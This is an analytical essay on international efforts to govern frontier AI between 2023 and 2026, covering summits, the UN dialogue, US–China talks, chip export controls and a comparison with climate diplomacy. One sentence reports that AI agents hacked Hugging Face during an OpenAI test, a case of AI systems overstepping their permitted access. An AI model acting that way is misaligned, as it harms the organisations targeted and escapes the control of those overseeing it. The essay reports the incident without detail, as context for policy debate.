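| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Members must by law assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights and democracy | National security and, for the most part, extreme risks |
| Company commitments in Seoul, 2024 | Companies promise not to develop or release models with intolerable risks | Any outside limit or penalty |
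| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments promise to set up a way to warn each other | Which incidents count |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Both presidents agree to keep humans involved in major operations | Any written text |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, from 2026 | Nothing beyond meeting | Binding decisions and military AI |
| Summit declarations since 2023, and the leaders' call of September 2026 | Nothing | Duties of any kind |

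The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Non-members can also join, and the United States, under President Biden, was among the first to sign. China took no part. Countries that join need not apply the convention to national security, and each can choose how to cover private companies. The convention might help someone who lost a job because of a biased algorithm, but it was not designed to prevent humans from losing control of AI.

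At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul the following May, 16 companies went further than the governments had. They promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company sets its own level, and no government can enforce the promise.

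Later summits drew more countries and paid less attention to catastrophic risks. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, writes that the third summit, in February 2025, covered topics from AI's energy use to its handling of less common languages, and that the mood had turned against regulation. The United States and Britain refused to sign even a weak declaration. A fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced another voluntary text, mainly about spreading AI's benefits.

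The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Every member state can take part in the Dialogue, which gives countries without frontier AI a say. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027.

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international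 body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The call does not create such an institution or define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed the call when it launched. The United States and China have about four fifths of the world's AI compute, so the signatories could not carry out their proposal without those two countries.

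*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, describes the rest of that week at the UN. Secretary-General Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The next day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test.

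Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks a treaty is the wrong priority. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says negotiating one would take years, while the EU and the United States could use existing laws to threaten company heads with prison or fines in the billions. That would be quicker, but it depends on an American government that shows little wish to restrain its companies, and it would not reassure either country about the other.

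### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Since they also negotiate over tariffs, they could offer concessions on trade in return for concessions on AI, but a trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks.

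Xi then came to Washington for a three-day summit. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, including today's chatbots. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the Chinese government's version of the agreement refers only to AI. The difference does no harm yet, but it would matter in a treaty that limited superintelligence and not other AI.

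Some people have compared the incident channel to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima. By that measure, AI diplomacy is moving quickly. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

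The two countries have better incentives to report incidents than to slow down. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a country 1, in embarrassment and lost secrets, and that the warning is worth 5 to the other side. If each is equally likely to have the next incident, each can expect to gain 2 from every future incident as long as both report. A country that hides an incident saves 1 but, if the other side finds out, loses all future warnings. If p is the chance that another incident follows, reporting is better when

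2p/(1 − p) > 1

which means when p is above one third. With AI incidents as frequent as they were in 2026, that condition probably holds. It would fail if a report revealed a valuable new ability that the rival lacked, because the cost of reporting would then be much higher than 1.

The two governments have to agree on definitions before the channel can work. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, expected the November session to discuss what counts as a major risk, how quickly each side must report an incident and what should happen if it doesn't (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Bessent also wanted to discuss how to assess advanced models before their release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

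### Shenzhen and the new chip controls

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation" should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its own account, China says only that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

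It is also unclear how much human involvement the agreement requires. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Under the looser reading, an officer could sign an order in the morning and let AI choose several hundred targets that afternoon. Even the stricter reading would limit only how armies use AI, so both countries could still build more powerful systems. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

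Trump went a little further on 20 November, when he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". He gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was still notable because he had insisted that regulation would help China win.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. Chinese companies could get around earlier controls by renting computing power in other countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that linked data centres count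 as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work among them. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also need licences.

The limit equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At typical efficiency, that many chips would take about a year to train a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 had 200,000 chips. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power abroad for ordinary business, but not for frontier training.

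According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule had not come into force by 18 November. The Commerce Department issued it at the direction of the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury, so Bessent was preparing safety talks with China and restricting its computing power in the same weeks. A Chinese official may see this as an attempt to win the AI race while discussing its dangers. But the rule also requires data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which inspectors would need to know to verify a future agreement.

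UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next session of the dialogue. But the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in early December, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

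### Companies that ask for rules

Some of the pressure for an agreement comes from people who build frontier AI. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down and did not call for an immediate halt.

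Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed him. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed American laws that would require developers to assess risks and admit outside testers, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

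Such a wait would slow progress more as AI speeds up research. If a new generation takes 180 days, adding 60 to 90 days slows progress by 25 to 33%. If AI cuts the time per generation to 60 days, the same wait slows progress by 50 to 60%. But a country that waited alone would lose a six-month lead after two or three generations if its rival worked at the same speed without waiting. Amodei's plan could allow some time for safety work under American law alone, but it would be hard to sustain without a similar rule in China.

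Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong were unenthusiastic about the idea. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount". Another expert, Gong Ke, objected to letting powerful people with vested interests set the pace. According to The Free Press Journal, Gao would still restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals, and Gong wants mandatory incident reporting and a shared definition of AI accidents. Agreement may therefore be easier on particular dangers than on the overall speed of development.

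In the United States, Trump's adviser David Sacks objected to Amodei's November plan, calling it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small competitor, and a rule that slowed everybody might protect Anthropic's position.

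But a company's self-interest does not show that a rule is bad. DuPont expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs when it supported limits on them, and the Montreal Protocol still eliminated nearly all of the chemicals it controls. A better test is whether a rule would restrain the company proposing it. A waiting period before using a much stronger model would fall mainly on the leading developers, including Anthropic, so the charge of self-interest is weaker against that proposal than against paperwork every developer would have to complete. Altman also says OpenAI has already slowed its internal development, to its real competitive disadvantage, though outsiders can't easily check this.

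In 1989, oil, coal and car companies set up the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits on greenhouse gas emissions for over a decade. AI companies also lobby against rules they dislike, but within about three years of the first widespread warnings, several of their leaders had asked governments to limit the companies' main product.

### Climate diplomacy at the same age

A fair comparison should start when each warning reached a wide audience. For climate change, that was probably 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. For AI, it was 2023, when company leaders and researchers signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

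| Years since the warning | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1988: governments set up the IPCC, and a conference in Toronto calls for a 20% cut in CO2 emissions by 2005 | 2023: governments sign the Bletchley Declaration |
| 1 | 1989: ministers in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, agree to stabilise emissions but set no date | 2024: companies make commitments in Seoul, and the Council of Europe opens its convention |
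| 2 | 1990: the IPCC publishes its first report, and the UN opens treaty talks | 2025: the UN creates its AI panel and dialogue |
| 3 | 1991: treaty negotiators hold their first sessions | 2026: the United States and China begin a dialogue |
| 4 | 1992: governments sign the framework convention | 2027: the UN dialogue meets in New York |

AI diplomacy is behind where climate diplomacy was at the same age. By the third year of climate diplomacy, negotiators were drafting a treaty that nearly every country would join, whereas governments have not opened treaty talks on frontier AI. But this comparison depends on the starting dates. Counted from the American scientific report of 1979, climate diplomacy went 11 years without treaty talks.

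Early progress on climate was a poor guide to later results. The 1988 Toronto conference urged a cut of a fifth in CO2 emissions by 2005, but fossil CO2 emissions rose by about a third over that period. Ozone diplomacy started more slowly but was more successful. By 1978, four years after Molina and Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, governments had agreed on little more than a research plan. Their first ozone treaty, in 1985, set no limits on CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol did so two years later.

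Domestic regulation may be a better sign of future international cooperation than early treaties. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, which showed that the largest producer would accept some cost even without an international agreement. By 1992 a few northern European countries had introduced carbon taxes, but the largest emitters had not. By this measure, AI looks more like climate change than ozone depletion. The EU has imposed legal obligations on the makers of large models, but it does not lead in frontier AI. China has no comprehensive AI law yet, and Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because governments rarely accept international obligations that they refuse to impose at home.

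Early texts can also have lasting effects. The 1992 climate convention listed the countries that had to act first, and governments still argue over that list when they discuss who should pay. Diplomats working on AI have so far concentrated on "human control" and military use. If negotiations settle on those subjects, limits on AI training may be harder to add later.

### A fast start or a familiar mistake?

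The strongest reason for optimism is that the United States and China, which matter far more than other countries, are talking early. Their presidents have discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, and the leading developers have told the Security Council that they want cooperation. Climate negotiators in 1991, by contrast, had to satisfy well over 100 governments while major industries worked against them. A short agreement between the United States and China could do more for AI safety than the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change did for the climate.

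On a pessimistic reading, governments are again making declarations that impose no duties. The United States and China now want AI under human control without saying what that means, just as the 1992 climate convention left "dangerous" interference undefined. Each country can sign such a text and carry on as before. Perlo argues that AI diplomats should therefore start work on binding agreements before experts settle their disagreements, as climate negotiators did in the 1990s. But Perlo also warns against repeating the mistake of the Kyoto negotiators, who paid too little attention to what the US Senate would ratify.

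The pessimistic reading is more convincing at present, mainly because AI changes much more in three years than the climate problem does. Between 1988 and 1991, the concentration of CO2 in the air rose by about 1%. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the UN panel estimates, those tasks became between 35 and 500 times longer over the three years to late 2026. Losing three years left climate negotiators with almost the same problem, but it leaves AI negotiators with a different one and less time to solve it.

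Perlo also suggests that governments draft possible agreements now, to have a text ready when severe risks become obvious. Drafting would take few resources and would not require the United States or China to slow down first. A limit on frontier AI would be much harder to write than the accident-reporting convention that followed Chernobyl. If governments started only after a serious incident, they might spend most of their remaining time agreeing on definitions.
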